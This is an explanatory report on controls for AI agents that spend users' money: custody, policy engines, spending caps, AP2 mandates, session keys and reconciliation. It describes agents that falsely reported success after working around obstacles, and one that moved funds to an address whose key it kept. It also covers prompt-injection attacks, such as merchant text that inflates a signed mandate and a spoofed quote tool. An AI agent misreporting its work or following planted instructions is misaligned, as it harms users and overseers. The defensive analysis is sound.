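The Treasury wants to regulate the safekeeping of UK-issued stablecoins under payments law when it is part of a payment service. Until it changes the law, the operator of an agent that pays in stablecoins may also need permission under the crypto rules. Firms told the Treasury that needing this additional permission would be a material barrier to stablecoin payments.

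### Pooled or individual accounts

Suppose an operator holds $2,000 for each of 500 users, or $1,000,000 in total, and a thief takes $100,000. If the money is pooled, $900,000 remains and every user receives $1,800. If each user has an individual account and the thief empties 50 of them, those 50 users each lose their full $2,000 and the other 450 lose nothing.

The average loss is $200 in both cases, and many people would prefer a certain loss of $200 to a one-in-ten chance of losing $2,000. Pooling is therefore a form of insurance if the thief takes the same total either way, but often a thief can take more from a pool. Someone who steals the credentials to one individual account can take at most $2,000, while someone who gains control of a pooled account can take $1,000,000 unless another safeguard stops the transfer.

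Pooling also exposes cautious users to losses from other users' riskier activity. Suppose one user lets an agent buy groceries from two shops, while another, with a $2,000 balance, lets it trade obscure tokens. If the agent loses the trader's $2,000, the trader's balance falls to zero and nobody else is affected. But if it loses $5,000 and the trader can't pay the difference, the pool is short by $3,000, and the grocery shopper's money partly covers the shortfall.

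Individual accounts help users in a bankruptcy only if the law treats them as separate. When a British payment firm fails, the administrator combines the safeguarded money and divides it in proportion to customers' claims. An operator could therefore open an account for each user and still have the money pooled if the accounts are in the operator's name. Delegated access to an account in the user's own name is more reliable, though the bank or broker holding the money could also fail.

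### Separate accounts for software that spends

An operator that holds users' money should give each user a separate wallet or sub-account, and should separate the keys as well as the balances. Crypto software commonly generates thousands of wallet addresses from one master secret, so a thief who copies that secret can empty every wallet, even though the blockchain shows a separate balance for each user. When the agent works for one user, its credentials should open only that user's account, so that an instruction planted on a web page cannot trick it into moving anyone else's money.

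The operator's treasury staff and affiliated companies should have no access to these accounts. The custodian should refuse any transfer to an address or account that belongs to the operator's group, except to pay a fee that is due. The custodian should apply this rule itself, because the operator's employees could change a rule that exists only in the operator's software. The derivatives company that FTX bought did not give the group's engineers access to its ledgers, and its customers' assets seem to have survived.

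Fees need particular care because they are the only legitimate way for users' money to reach the operator. Under CASS 15, a firm calculating how much it must safeguard can deduct fees that are due and allowed by the customer's contract, as long as this doesn't take the customer's balance below zero. Agents complicate this because they are expensive to run. An agent may use $3 of computing to save its user $5, or buy market data from a dozen servers before making a trade. If it pays for these from the wallet it uses for purchases, the operator's running costs become hard to distinguish from the user's spending.

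In a cleaner design, the operator pays for computing, data and network fees from its own account and then bills the user on a fixed date. Many blockchains let someone other than the sender pay the network fee, so the user's wallet doesn't need a spare balance for fees. Because the operator advances the money, it has a reason to stop a malfunctioning agent that keeps buying the same data.

No account should be exempt from the rule against negative balances, including the operator's test accounts and any affiliate that trades on the platform. FTX had such an exemption, and it cost customers billions. The safest ledger has no setting that allows an exemption. Even so, ordinary accounts will sometimes go negative. A user might add money by card and let the agent spend it before the card payment is reversed. Two payments that together exceed the balance might also pass the balance check at the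 same moment.

The FCA prevents one customer's debt from reducing the money safeguarded for others by requiring a firm to add up what it owes each customer "ignoring any negative balances". Suppose one user has $600, another has $400 and a third is overdrawn by $100. The balances add up to $900, but the firm must safeguard $1,000, so it has to put in $100 of its own money and collect the debt later. If it set aside only $900, the third user's debt would leave the other two $100 short.

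An agent that works for many users should also keep each user's money separate. Suppose a hotel owes Ana a $300 refund and Ben owes the same hotel $300 for a room. The agent could avoid both payments by moving $300 from Ben to Ana in the ledger. But if the hotel then disputes the refund, Ana has Ben's money and Ben's room is unpaid. American brokers can offset one customer's loan against another's cash because the loan is backed by collateral, but an expected refund is not.

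Combining users' orders is less dangerous than netting them. An agent that buys the same fund for 200 people may get a better price with one large order. The operator should record each person's share before the agent places the order and divide a partly completed order by a fixed rule. If the agent assigns the trades afterwards, it could give the best prices to favored accounts, an abuse that regulators have long pursued among human fund managers.

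### What separation costs, and the case for pooling

Individual accounts can be too expensive for small balances. If a bank charged $1 a month for each account, an operator with 100,000 users would pay $1.2 million a year. The yearly fee of $12 per user would be 24% of a $50 balance. Blockchain wallets cost little or nothing to create, but moving money between them usually carries a fee. A one-cent fee is about 7% of a 14-cent data purchase, the average payment over x402 in Visa's figures. With a pooled account, the operator could record thousands of such purchases in its ledger and settle them with one transfer.

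Separation also leaves cash idle. If an agent may need to pay on four blockchains, a user with $100 would have to keep $25 on each or wait while the agent moves money to the right one. A pool can keep most of its money on the blockchains where its users spend the most, so any one user can usually spend the full $100 on any of the four without waiting. Payment firms made a related complaint to the FCA, and one said that receiving money directly into designated accounts would require it to keep more cash available and would disrupt cross-border payments.

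Some firms also struggle to find a bank that will open a designated account for them. Insurance only partly avoids this problem, because the firm still needs such an account to receive a payout. Firms told the FCA that it is hard to buy the right amount of cover when the sum they hold varies by season. An agent platform's balances could change much faster.

These are good reasons to pool money that an agent is about to spend, but they do not apply to savings left untouched for months. An operator could keep $1,960 of each user's $2,000 in an individual account and put the other $40 into a shared pool for quick payments. With 500 users, the pool would hold $20,000, and a thief who emptied it would take at most $40 from each user. The operator could promise to cover that loss from its own reserve. A British payment firm would have to keep the reserve in a separate account from the pool, while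 an American futures broker could keep both in the same account.

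## Limiting what an agent may spend or trade

Separate accounts don't prevent an agent from using the correct account to pay the wrong person. Preventing that requires a limit on the agent's actions that is enforced outside the model. An operator can write "never spend more than $400" in the prompt, and a good model will usually comply. But if a mistake or a planted instruction leads the model to write a tool call for $4,000, the payment service receives that order and has no access to the prompt.

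In Liu's negotiation tests, a separate program worked much better than extra instructions at preventing unauthorized agreements. A policy engine applies the same idea to payments.

### How a policy engine checks a payment

Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon hotel proposes to pay $372 by card. Before the order reaches the card network, the policy engine receives the payment details, the user's mandate and a record of what the agent has already spent. It checks the payment against each rule, such as the $400 limit and the permission's expiry date. If the payment passes every rule, the engine approves it. Otherwise, the engine refuses it or sends it to a person, depending on which rule it breaks.

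The engine should take the payee's account number from the payment order itself, since a manipulated model could describe a thief's account as the hotel's. The engine should ignore the model's reasons for paying, because an attacker may have supplied them.

A policy engine is useful only if the agent has no other way to pay. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose a design in which the model can gather information and suggest a payment but never gets the account credentials or signing keys. After the engine approves a payment, the system issues a short-lived credential that works only once and only for that exact transaction. They are executives of ChainIT, which sells this kind of system, but the principle doesn't depend on their product.

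In their design, each rule also returns a reason code, so the agent can tell the user why a payment failed. This might have helped in Cobo's two cases, where agents worked around an obstacle and then reported success. But a detailed refusal can also help a manipulated agent evade the rule. If the agent learns that the limit is $350, it might split a $372 payment into two payments of $186. The engine therefore needs to limit totals as well as single payments.

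### The rules and their gaps

Most policy engines combine several of the following rules, because each leaves something open.

| Rule | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | No payment above $400 | Many smaller payments |
| Cumulative spend | No more than $1,000 in any 24 hours | Losses up to the cap, every day until someone notices |
| Approved recipients | Only the landlord, the electricity company and two shops | Bad purchases from an approved shop |
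| Asset type | Only dollars or one named stablecoin | Paying too much in a permitted currency |
| Expiry | Permission ends on 30 June | Anything before that date |
| Cooling-off delay | The first payment to a new recipient waits 24 hours | Payments that nobody looks at during the wait |
| Second approval | A person confirms anything above $500 | A person who approves without reading |
| Revocation | The user can cancel the permission at any time | Payments already made |

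A list of approved recipients is the strongest protection against theft, because an attacker who takes over the agent can pay only people the user already pays. Such a list suits an agent that pays household bills. An agent that books the cheapest hotel it can find has to pay strangers, so its operator must rely more on spending limits and payment delays.

A cooling-off delay is especially useful for crypto payments, which usually can't be reversed. The user has to hear about the payment during the delay through a channel the agent doesn't control, because an agent with access to the user's email could delete the warning, by mistake or because of a planted instruction. The same delay should apply when someone raises a limit or adds a recipient, since an attacker could otherwise change the rules first, but lowering a limit should take effect at once.

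Revoking an agent's permission works only if whoever enforces the permission learns of the change. A bank that checks an agent's status once a day might accept its payments for hours after the user cancels the permission. Blackburn and colleagues would allow a recently stored status for low-risk payments but require a live check for riskier ones.

Limits on total spending can also fail when payments arrive together. Suppose an agent has spent $900 of a $1,000 cap and sends two $80 orders at the same moment. If the engine checks each order against the remaining $100, it approves both, and total spending reaches $1,060. Blackburn and colleagues prevent this by reserving part of the cap before approving a payment. The first order reserves $80, so the second has only $20 available and fails. If the connection drops and it is unclear whether a payment went through, the engine should keep the reservation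 until the outcome is known.

### Where to put the limit

A bank or card issuer can enforce a limit even if an attacker controls the operator's servers. The bank or issuer usually receives the amount and the merchant's name, but not the user's request, so it can't tell whether the agent booked the right hotel. A rule that allows purchases only at supermarkets won't stop an agent from buying gift cards there. The limit also fails if the agent has another card, or if it logs in with the user's own password, because the bank then can't distinguish the agent from the user.

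A payment protocol can carry the user's limits with the payment, so that several firms can check them. This safeguard fails if the limits were wrong when the user signed them, or if the firms skip the checks.

In a smart-contract wallet, a program on the blockchain holds the money and enforces the limits, so neither the operator nor the agent can make an exception. A bug in the program can defeat the limits, and so can an administrator key that lets someone replace them.

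The operator's server can apply the most detailed rules because it has the most information, including the user's request and the agent's recent activity. But the operator's staff or an intruder can change those rules. FTX's exemption for Alameda was a setting of this kind. It is probably best to put detailed rules on the operator's server and a simpler, firm cap with the custodian, so that the cap still applies if someone gets past the operator's rules.

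### Signed mandates in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns a user's permission into a signed digital document, also called a mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the user authorized a purchase, and a payment mandate shows the firms handling the money that the user authorized the payment. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, handles purchases in the user's absence:

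1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that state the user's conditions, such as one camera for no more than $50. A screen that does not depend on a language model shows them to the user, who approves them. The mandates name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The user leaves. The agent finds a camera, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
3. The agent writes "closed" mandates for that purchase and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
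4. The merchant checks the checkout mandates. The credential provider, which looks after the user's payment details, checks the payment mandates and issues a token for the payment.

The check fails if the agent signs a closed mandate for $80 under an open mandate with a $50 limit, or if someone attaches the payment mandate to a different checkout. A closed mandate works only once, while an open one can cover several purchases if its conditions allow this and the total stays within its budget.

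These signatures protect a mandate after someone signs it, but they do not protect the agent from manipulation while it drafts one. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) pointed out this weakness in version 0.1. In that study, attackers used planted text to change how a shopping agent ranked products and to extract users' data. Other researchers found that someone could reuse version 0.1 mandates undetected. Google has since added defenses against reuse, but planted text remains a problem.

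Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them high. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A second model in the agent is supposed to compare the draft mandate with the user's request, but a software update has made its instructions too lenient. The merchant claims on its product page that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. The user sees the merchant's explanation but no warning, and approves the mandate. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

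The attack works only if several things go wrong at once, including the faulty update and the user overlooking the higher ceiling, but it doesn't require a forged signature or stolen key. Aviv and colleagues recommend that a fixed program compare the mandate with the user's limit and reject a higher ceiling, regardless of what is on the merchant's page. The approval screen should also show the exact maximum and a notice if the mandate doesn't restrict the payee.

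Another demonstration exploited software that several firms shared. A merchant's competitor set up a price-quote tool with almost the same name as the official one, and some agents sent it their requests. The competitor returned correct prices, so nobody noticed, but it collected live transaction numbers. It then used those numbers to get the credential provider to perform operations that the competitor should not have had access to.

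Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own test system. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues had described the protocol as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. AP2 therefore has little track record against real attackers. According to Google's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* site, two FIDO working groups will continue standardizing it.

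### Temporary keys for crypto wallets

An agent that holds the signing key of a simple crypto wallet can spend everything in it. In a smart-contract wallet, the owner can keep the main key and give the agent a temporary key with narrower powers, often called a session key. For example, the session key might work for seven days and allow payments of up to $50 a day, in one stablecoin, to two addresses. A thief who copied it could pay only those two addresses.

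Many such wallets on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for programmable transactions, follow the ERC-4337 standard. The agent signs a request and submits it to a shared program, which runs the wallet's checks before the wallet carries out the transaction. Since an Ethereum upgrade in May 2025, ordinary accounts have also been able to use this kind of wallet code.

*SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with simpler ways to delegate spending. With a token allowance, the owner approves a maximum total that one address may take. A basic allowance has no daily limit or expiry date, and apps often request an unlimited one to avoid asking again. Another approach lets the agent use only certain functions of a program, which restricts what it can do but not necessarily how much it can spend. Programmable wallets can limit both the total an agent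 spends and how often it pays.

An agent can still lose money without breaking any of these rules, a problem that Zhang and colleagues call misuse under valid authorization. For example, if the agent's key allows trades only on one well-known exchange, an attacker could trick the agent into buying $50 of a worthless token there every day. So the wallet also needs a rule about which tokens the agent may receive and at what price.

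The main key needs at least as much protection as the money. If it is stored on the same computer as the agent, an attacker who takes over that computer can use it to bypass the temporary key's limits.

### The most an agent can lose

A cap on cumulative spending puts a ceiling on the loss from a faulty or manipulated agent. Let B be the balance the agent can reach, C the cap for any rolling 24 hours, and T the number of days from the first wrong payment until someone stops the agent. Divide that time into 24-hour periods, counting any part of a day as a whole one. The agent can spend at most C in each period and at most B overall, so:

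*Maximum loss = the smaller of B and C × T, with T rounded up to whole days*

With a balance of $5,000, a cap of $1,000 in any 24 hours and one day until detection, the user can lose at most $1,000. If the cap instead resets at midnight, the user can lose up to $2,000, because the agent can spend $1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $1,000 two minutes later. The table uses the same balance and cap.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Rolling 24-hour cap | Cap that resets at midnight |
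|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 day | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 2.5 days | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| 7 days | $5,000 | $5,000 |

A user who only reads a monthly statement could lose the whole $5,000 under either cap, so prompt notifications matter as much as the size of the cap.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- All the agent's ways of paying count towards one cap. If it has a card and a wallet with separate $1,000 caps, it can spend $2,000 a day.
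- The agent can't raise the cap, and the account doesn't refill automatically from the user's savings.
- The engine counts payments that are still in progress, so simultaneous orders can't exceed the cap.
- The engine values each payment correctly. If it prices a token at a hundredth of its real value, the agent can send a hundred times too much.
- A payment can't cost the user more than its amount. This excludes borrowing, and also subscriptions, where a $10 payment today may commit the user to many more.

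An operator needs a cap on total spending across all users as well as a limit for each user, because a single fault can affect everyone. If the same faulty update or planted web page causes 10,000 agents to spend their full daily limit of $1,000, the total loss is $10 million. If those agents normally spend $30 each per day, or $300,000 in total, a system-wide daily cap of $600,000 leaves room for a busy day and reduces the maximum daily loss by 94%.

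A system-wide cap creates a new risk, because an attacker who uses it up can stop everyone's payments. One solution is to keep paying established recipients, such as landlords, after the system reaches the cap and hold only payments to new ones. The operator can also watch for many agents suddenly paying the same unfamiliar recipient, which could reveal an attack well before the total reaches $600,000.

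### Trading agents and Knight Capital

Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, has required brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading venue to run automatic checks before those orders reach the market. The checks must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an obviously wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer who sends the orders.

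Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, showed what can happen when these checks are incomplete. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician updating Knight's order-routing software in July 2012 missed one of eight servers. The update reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which was still on the missed server. Knight had moved the code that tracked when this function had bought or sold enough.

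When the market opened on 1 August, the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted positions, but nothing stopped orders automatically when the account exceeded it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

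Knight lost its own money through a fault in ordinary software, but an AI agent can place orders just as quickly. A person who has to diagnose the fault before stopping it may be too slow. An automatic check that compared the number of shares traded with the number customers had ordered could have stopped Knight's server within seconds.

The market access rule mainly protects brokers and markets, so it may not stop an agent from losing its user's savings through bad trades. A spending cap may not prevent this either if the agent can borrow. For example, if an agent deposits $1,000 as margin for a $10,000 position and the price falls 15% overnight, the position loses $1,500. The user may then owe $500 on top of the $1,000 the agent spent.

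Short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less, causes a similar problem. An agent that short sells 100 shares at $20 receives $2,000, so the sale doesn't count against a spending cap. If the price rises to $70, buying the shares back costs $7,000 and the user loses $5,000. The possible loss has no upper limit because the share price can keep rising.

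The simplest solution is for the broker to prohibit borrowing and short selling and limit the total value of what the agent holds. With a $1,000 limit, the agent can't lose more than $1,000 on its current positions. But it could then buy again and lose more, so the broker should subtract past losses from the limit until the user resets it. After a $300 loss, for example, the agent could hold only $700 of investments. An order to sell automatically at a certain price is less reliable, because the market can jump past that price before anyone buys.

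The broker should enforce these limits even if the model seems careful, as the models in Ling and colleagues' long simulation did at first.

### Proposals in Britain and Singapore

Existing payment rules generally assume that a customer approves each transaction when it is made. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, argues that users should be able to give an agent "bounded, revocable consent", which firms must be able to verify in real time. Open banking permissions in Britain already have limits and expiry dates, but they require a person to click "approve", which doesn't suit an agent that works for weeks. Mills also points out that revocation differs between platforms, so a user who wants to stop an agent may have to cancel its access in several places.

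Mills recommends that the FCA consider setting minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including a verifiable mandate that states its scope, its limits and how the user can revoke it. Mills would prefer to develop the standards through open finance, which extends open banking to products such as savings and insurance, but people may adopt agents faster than open finance develops. Chmiel (2026) reports in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* that at least ten brokers had connected AI agents to live client accounts by the time the review appeared in July.

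On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a more detailed proposal for checks before execution, a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). MAS developed it with eight companies, including JPMorganChase, Visa and Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026).

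Under SAFR, an agent's proposed action goes through a checkpoint before it is carried out. The system confirms that the agent is registered, retrieves the applicable rules and tests the action against them. As Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains, the rules can come from the law, the firm's policies or the user's mandate. The system then approves the action, denies it, sends it to a person, or lets it proceed and flags it for monitoring. Flagging makes sense for a card payment that the bank can reverse, but for a crypto transfer the flag may come too late to recover the money.

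According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can install SAFR either by building the agent to record each action it proposes or by placing a gateway between the agent and other systems to intercept the agent's calls. A gateway is probably safer for payments because it checks the actual order. With the first method, a manipulated agent could propose one payment and send another, unless the software that executes payments compares the two.

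SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS made no commitment and gave no timetable when asked whether SAFR could become mandatory. MAS head Chia Der Jiun has also warned consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts (Goh, 2026). MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that would let banks check what an agent may do before it transacts.

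Ravi Menon, the former head of MAS, has asked why anyone would give an AI agent looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). An agent's boundaries should arguably be tighter, because a manager's mistake usually affects one firm's clients, while a fault in a popular model could affect many firms at once.

### When to ask a person

Human approval can catch mistakes that fixed rules miss. A policy engine may approve a $372 hotel because the price is under $400, while the user would notice at once that the hotel is in the wrong city. Approval also lets the user stop an irreversible payment before it goes through.

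People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in a thousand is wrong, the user will see a bad one only about every 50 days. Attackers can exploit this. In 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password kept sending login requests to the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one.

Approval fatigue could get worse if firms can't tell who is liable for an outside agent's errors. Mills expects such firms to require their own confirmation at every step. Each firm would be acting sensibly, but the user would face more requests and probably read fewer of them.

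The policy engine should handle routine payments and ask the user only about unusual ones. Blackburn and colleagues would require approval when the agent wants to pay someone new, send money to a changed account, exceed its usual amount or make a payment that can't be reversed. An operator could start with these conditions and check how often users refuse. If they almost never do, they may not be reading the requests, or the conditions may be too broad.

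The wording of the approval request also matters. In the $80 camera attack, the user approved a higher limit because the merchant's explanation made it look normal. A fixed program should write the request and show the payee, the exact maximum, and anything that differs from the user's original instructions. The approval should cover only that payment. Blackburn and colleagues do this by attaching the approval to a hash of the transaction, so the approval becomes invalid if anyone changes the amount or the recipient.

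If the user doesn't answer, the payment should lapse. The user will sometimes miss a cheap hotel room or a pair of concert tickets as a result. Users who want to avoid this can approve a small budget for such purchases in advance, and they can then lose no more than that budget.

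## Matching the records to the money

Spending limits and approvals work before a payment goes out. Afterwards, someone has to check that the payment matched what the user allowed, and that the remaining money covers everything the operator owes its users. Firms do this through reconciliation, which means comparing independent records of the same money and explaining every difference. Reconciliation can't stop a wrong payment, but it limits how long an error or theft can continue unnoticed.

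### The procedure

Suppose an operator keeps users' money in accounts at two banks and reconciles them every night.

1. Choose a cut-off time, such as midnight, and take every figure as of that moment. Otherwise, money that moves from one bank to the other during the count could appear in both balances.
2. Add up what the ledger shows the operator owes each user, counting overdrawn balances as zero. The total is $1,204,300.
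3. Get the account balances directly from the banks, without passing them through the agent or anyone who can move the money. They add up to $1,203,800, which is $500 less than the operator owes.
4. Match individual entries by reference number, amount and payee, and set aside those that agree.
5. Explain the timing differences. A $300 transfer left the first bank at 11:50 p.m. and had not reached the second by midnight, so neither balance includes it. That leaves a break of $200.
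6. Classify the break. It might be a missing entry, a duplicate payment, a wrong amount, a bank fee or a theft.
7. Pay $200 of the operator's own money into the users' accounts the same day, without waiting to learn the cause.
8. Report any break that remains open, with its size, its age and the name of the person investigating it.

Paying in the $200 at once protects users if money is really missing, and the operator can take it back if the ledger turns out to be wrong. An operator that can't afford the payment has a much bigger problem than the break, and its regulator needs to know.

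Someone must also check the next day that the $300 arrived. A dishonest operator could explain away any shortfall by recording a transfer that doesn't exist, so each timing difference should come with the sending bank's confirmation and a deadline. If the money hasn't arrived by the deadline, the difference becomes a break too.

A surplus also needs an explanation. If the banks hold $200 more than the ledger total, the operator may well have received a deposit that it has not yet credited to anyone. Treating that deposit as profit would take money from a user who hasn't noticed it is missing.

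### What British and American rules require

In Britain, the FCA's *Payments and Electronic Money (Safeguarding) Instrument 2025* (2025), which took effect in May 2026, divides this procedure into an internal and an external check. The internal check compares what a firm owes its customers with the money its books show it holding. The external check compares those books with the bank's records. Separating the checks helps to locate an error. If the operator in the example has $1,204,300 in its books, including the transfer in progress, the internal check shows no discrepancy and the external check shows the $200 discrepancy, so money must have left the bank without the operator recording it.

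This works only if the firm keeps its own books. An operator that copied the bank's figures into its books would be comparing the bank's records with themselves. The rules therefore require the firm to use internal records, not bank statements, for the internal check. It may build those records from outside data only where no other method is reasonable.

Firms must do both checks at least once every "reconciliation day" and cover any shortfall by the end of that day. If a firm's books and the bank's records disagree and the firm can't resolve the difference immediately, it must assume that the record requiring more money is right and add its own money. Another daily check confirms that money reached a designated account on time. Firms must tell the FCA without delay if they can't complete a reconciliation or cover a shortfall. They must also report a material shortfall if they discover that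 one existed at any time in the previous twelve months.

In the United States, futures brokers must calculate every business day how much customer money they should be holding, and finish by noon on the next business day. Stockbrokers whose credits in the reserve formula average at least $500 million have had to calculate their reserves daily since 30 June 2026, according to *Daily Customer and Broker-Dealer Proprietary Account (PAB) Reserve Computations*, a notice from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator.

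The SEC's *Daily Computation of Customer and Broker-Dealer Reserve Requirements* (2025) also lowers the required deposit for brokers that calculate daily, by letting them reduce their debits by 2% instead of 3% before subtracting them from their credits. For a broker with $700 million of customer loans, the deposit falls by $7 million. But the reserve formula uses the broker's own books, so a false entry produces a false result unless someone compares the books with outside records.

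These timetables follow working days. British reconciliation days exclude weekends and bank holidays, so a firm could reconcile on the Thursday before Easter and not again until the following Tuesday. SEC staff let large brokers skip the calculation on holidays and some neighboring days, which in 2026 included Thanksgiving and the Friday after it. Agents keep spending on all of these days. The British rules require reconciliation "as frequently as necessary" and at least once each reconciliation day, but an operator whose agents shop all weekend would struggle to argue that the minimum is enough.

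### The user's permission as a third record

Reconciling the operator's records with the bank's doesn't show whether the user wanted the payment. This matters less when people pay by hand, because they know what they ordered. When an agent pays, the operator needs a separate record of what the user authorized.

Suppose the $200 break came from ten purchases. Ten users each allowed an agent to spend $50, and each agent reported paying $50, but the bank paid $70 each time. The operator builds its ledger from the agents' reports, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. Comparing the ledger with the bank's records would reveal the missing $200. But a hurried employee, or a program that matches entries automatically, could then close the break by changing each ledger entry to $70. The ledger would then match the bank's records, even though each user had paid $20 more than they allowed.

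If the operator also compares the bank's records with the users' permissions, it can see that each user agreed to only $50. It should then put $20 back into each user's balance while it finds out whether the agent or the merchant was at fault. The table shows other combinations, again for a ledger built from the agent's reports.

| User allowed | Agent reported | Bank paid | Possible cause | Would comparing only the ledger and the bank find it? |
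|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $70 | The merchant overcharged, or the agent's report was false | Yes |
| $50 | $70 | $70 | The agent overspent and reported it accurately | No |
| $50 | $50 | Nothing | The payment failed or is still in progress | Yes |
| $50 | $50 | $50 twice | The agent's software repeated the order after losing its connection | Yes |
| $50 to a pharmacy | $50 to the pharmacy | $50 to a stranger | Someone changed the account number | Only if the comparison includes the payee |
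| Nothing | Nothing | $50 | Someone stole the agent's credentials | Yes |

In the first Cobo case, where the agent doubled the user's margin and reported success, an automatic comparison of this kind could have raised an alarm within seconds.

The record of permission should come from the user's approval or signed mandate, not from the agent's summary of what the user wanted.

Some mismatches are legitimate. A $50 restaurant bill may become $58 after a tip, and a purchase in a foreign currency may cost slightly more by the time the card network settles it. The matching program should therefore use the final amount and accept only the kinds of difference that the user agreed to beforehand. If the user allowed $100 a week for groceries, the program should compare the week's total with that limit.

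The records can match the money exactly even when the agent has made a bad purchase, such as a hotel in the wrong city. Finding out why the agent chose that hotel requires a record of what it read and did.

### Matching around the clock

A ledger can show far more money than its operator holds. On 6 February 2026, an employee of the South Korean crypto exchange Bithumb entered bitcoin instead of Korean won while paying small promotional rewards. The exchange credited users with about 620,000 bitcoin, worth more than 60 trillion won (over $40 billion), but held only 40,000 to 50,000, according to Financial News (2026). That report gives 695 recipients, while The Korea Times (2026) gives 249. The lower figure fits the total better, since 695 rewards of 2,000 bitcoin would come to almost 1.4 million.

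The bitcoin existed only as entries in Bithumb's ledger, but the error distorted prices on the exchange, and Bithumb had to compensate users. Inspectors then examined South Korea's five main exchanges. Three compared their ledgers with their wallets only once every 24 hours, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). The inspectors also found that exchanges were not properly prepared to halt transactions if the comparison revealed a large gap.

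The FSC decided to require a comparison every five minutes and an automatic halt after a large mismatch, and planned to have the new systems ready by May. It also wants software to block any payout whose unit or quantity differs from what the exchange planned. In effect, this checks a payment against its authorization before it goes out. That check would have protected Bithumb better than the five-minute comparison, which could still have left users time to sell bitcoin that didn't exist.

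Five-minute matching would be more useful against theft. In November 2025, 44.5 billion won of crypto left Upbit, another Korean exchange, for unauthorized wallets within 54 minutes, The Korea Times reports. An exchange that reconciled every five minutes would have checked its wallets about ten times in that period, while one that reconciled daily might not have checked them at all.

The operator has to decide how large a break should stop payments. If it holds $1.2 million and its unexplained differences rarely exceed $500, it might stop all its agents when a break reaches $5,000. The ten $20 overcharges would fall far below that threshold, so the operator also needs a time limit. For example, it could pause an agent if any break involving that agent stays open for two days.

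Frequent matching also causes more false alarms, because some payments are always in progress. Each payment method therefore needs its own deadline, perhaps a minute for an instant bank transfer and several days for a card purchase. A surplus should prompt an investigation but not an automatic halt. Anyone can send coins to a public blockchain address, so an automatic halt would let an attacker shut down the platform by sending a small amount.

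Stopping everything can hurt users badly, as the Synapse freeze did. An operator that can cover the shortfall should stop its agents and its own withdrawals but let users keep withdrawing money themselves. If it can't cover the shortfall, it has to stop users' withdrawals too, because otherwise those who withdrew first would get all their money and leave the loss to everyone else.

### Currencies, coins and unknown addresses

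An operator that holds several currencies or coins should match its records to its holdings separately for each one. The British rules require payment firms to compare cash currency by currency and investments by quantity, not value. Suppose an operator owes users 10 bitcoin and $1,000,000 but holds 9 bitcoin and $1,100,000. The total values match when a bitcoin costs $100,000, but if the price rises to $150,000, the operator is $50,000 short. FTX took a similar risk on a far larger scale when it counted its own token as cover for money owed to customers.

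A British firm may hold a different currency from the one it owes, but each time it does the internal check it must adjust the amount using the previous day's closing exchange rate. If it owes €1,000 but holds dollars, and the euro rises from $1.10 to $1.15, it needs $1,150 instead of $1,100. Daily adjustment works reasonably well for major currencies but less well for a token whose price can rise 20% in an hour, so an operator that owes users such a token should hold the token itself.

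On a blockchain, the operator can look up its balances without asking a bank, and can use a particular block (a numbered batch of transactions) as the cut-off. It should identify each token by the address of the program that issued it, because anyone can create a worthless token with the same name as a popular stablecoin.

The operator can count only the money at addresses it knows about. In Cobo's second case, the agent created a new address and moved the user's $2 there. Checking the listed wallet would have shown that $2 was missing, but not that the agent still had the key to the new address. To prevent this, only the custodian's software should be able to create addresses, and it should register each one before use. A separate program can then check every outgoing transfer and flag any sent to an address that is neither registered nor an approved payee's.

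The register should also show who can sign for each address and when they last did so. If the operator has lost the key to an address, the blockchain still shows the full balance there, even though nobody can spend it.

### Pooled accounts at American banks

When an operator pools its users' money at an American bank, the bank may not know who the users are. If the bank fails, they could lose much of their deposit insurance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures each owner for up to $250,000 if good records show who owns what. Otherwise, it treats the money as belonging to whoever is named on the account. Without such records, 500 users with $2,000 each would share $250,000 of coverage, or $500 per user, assuming the operator had no other deposits at the bank.

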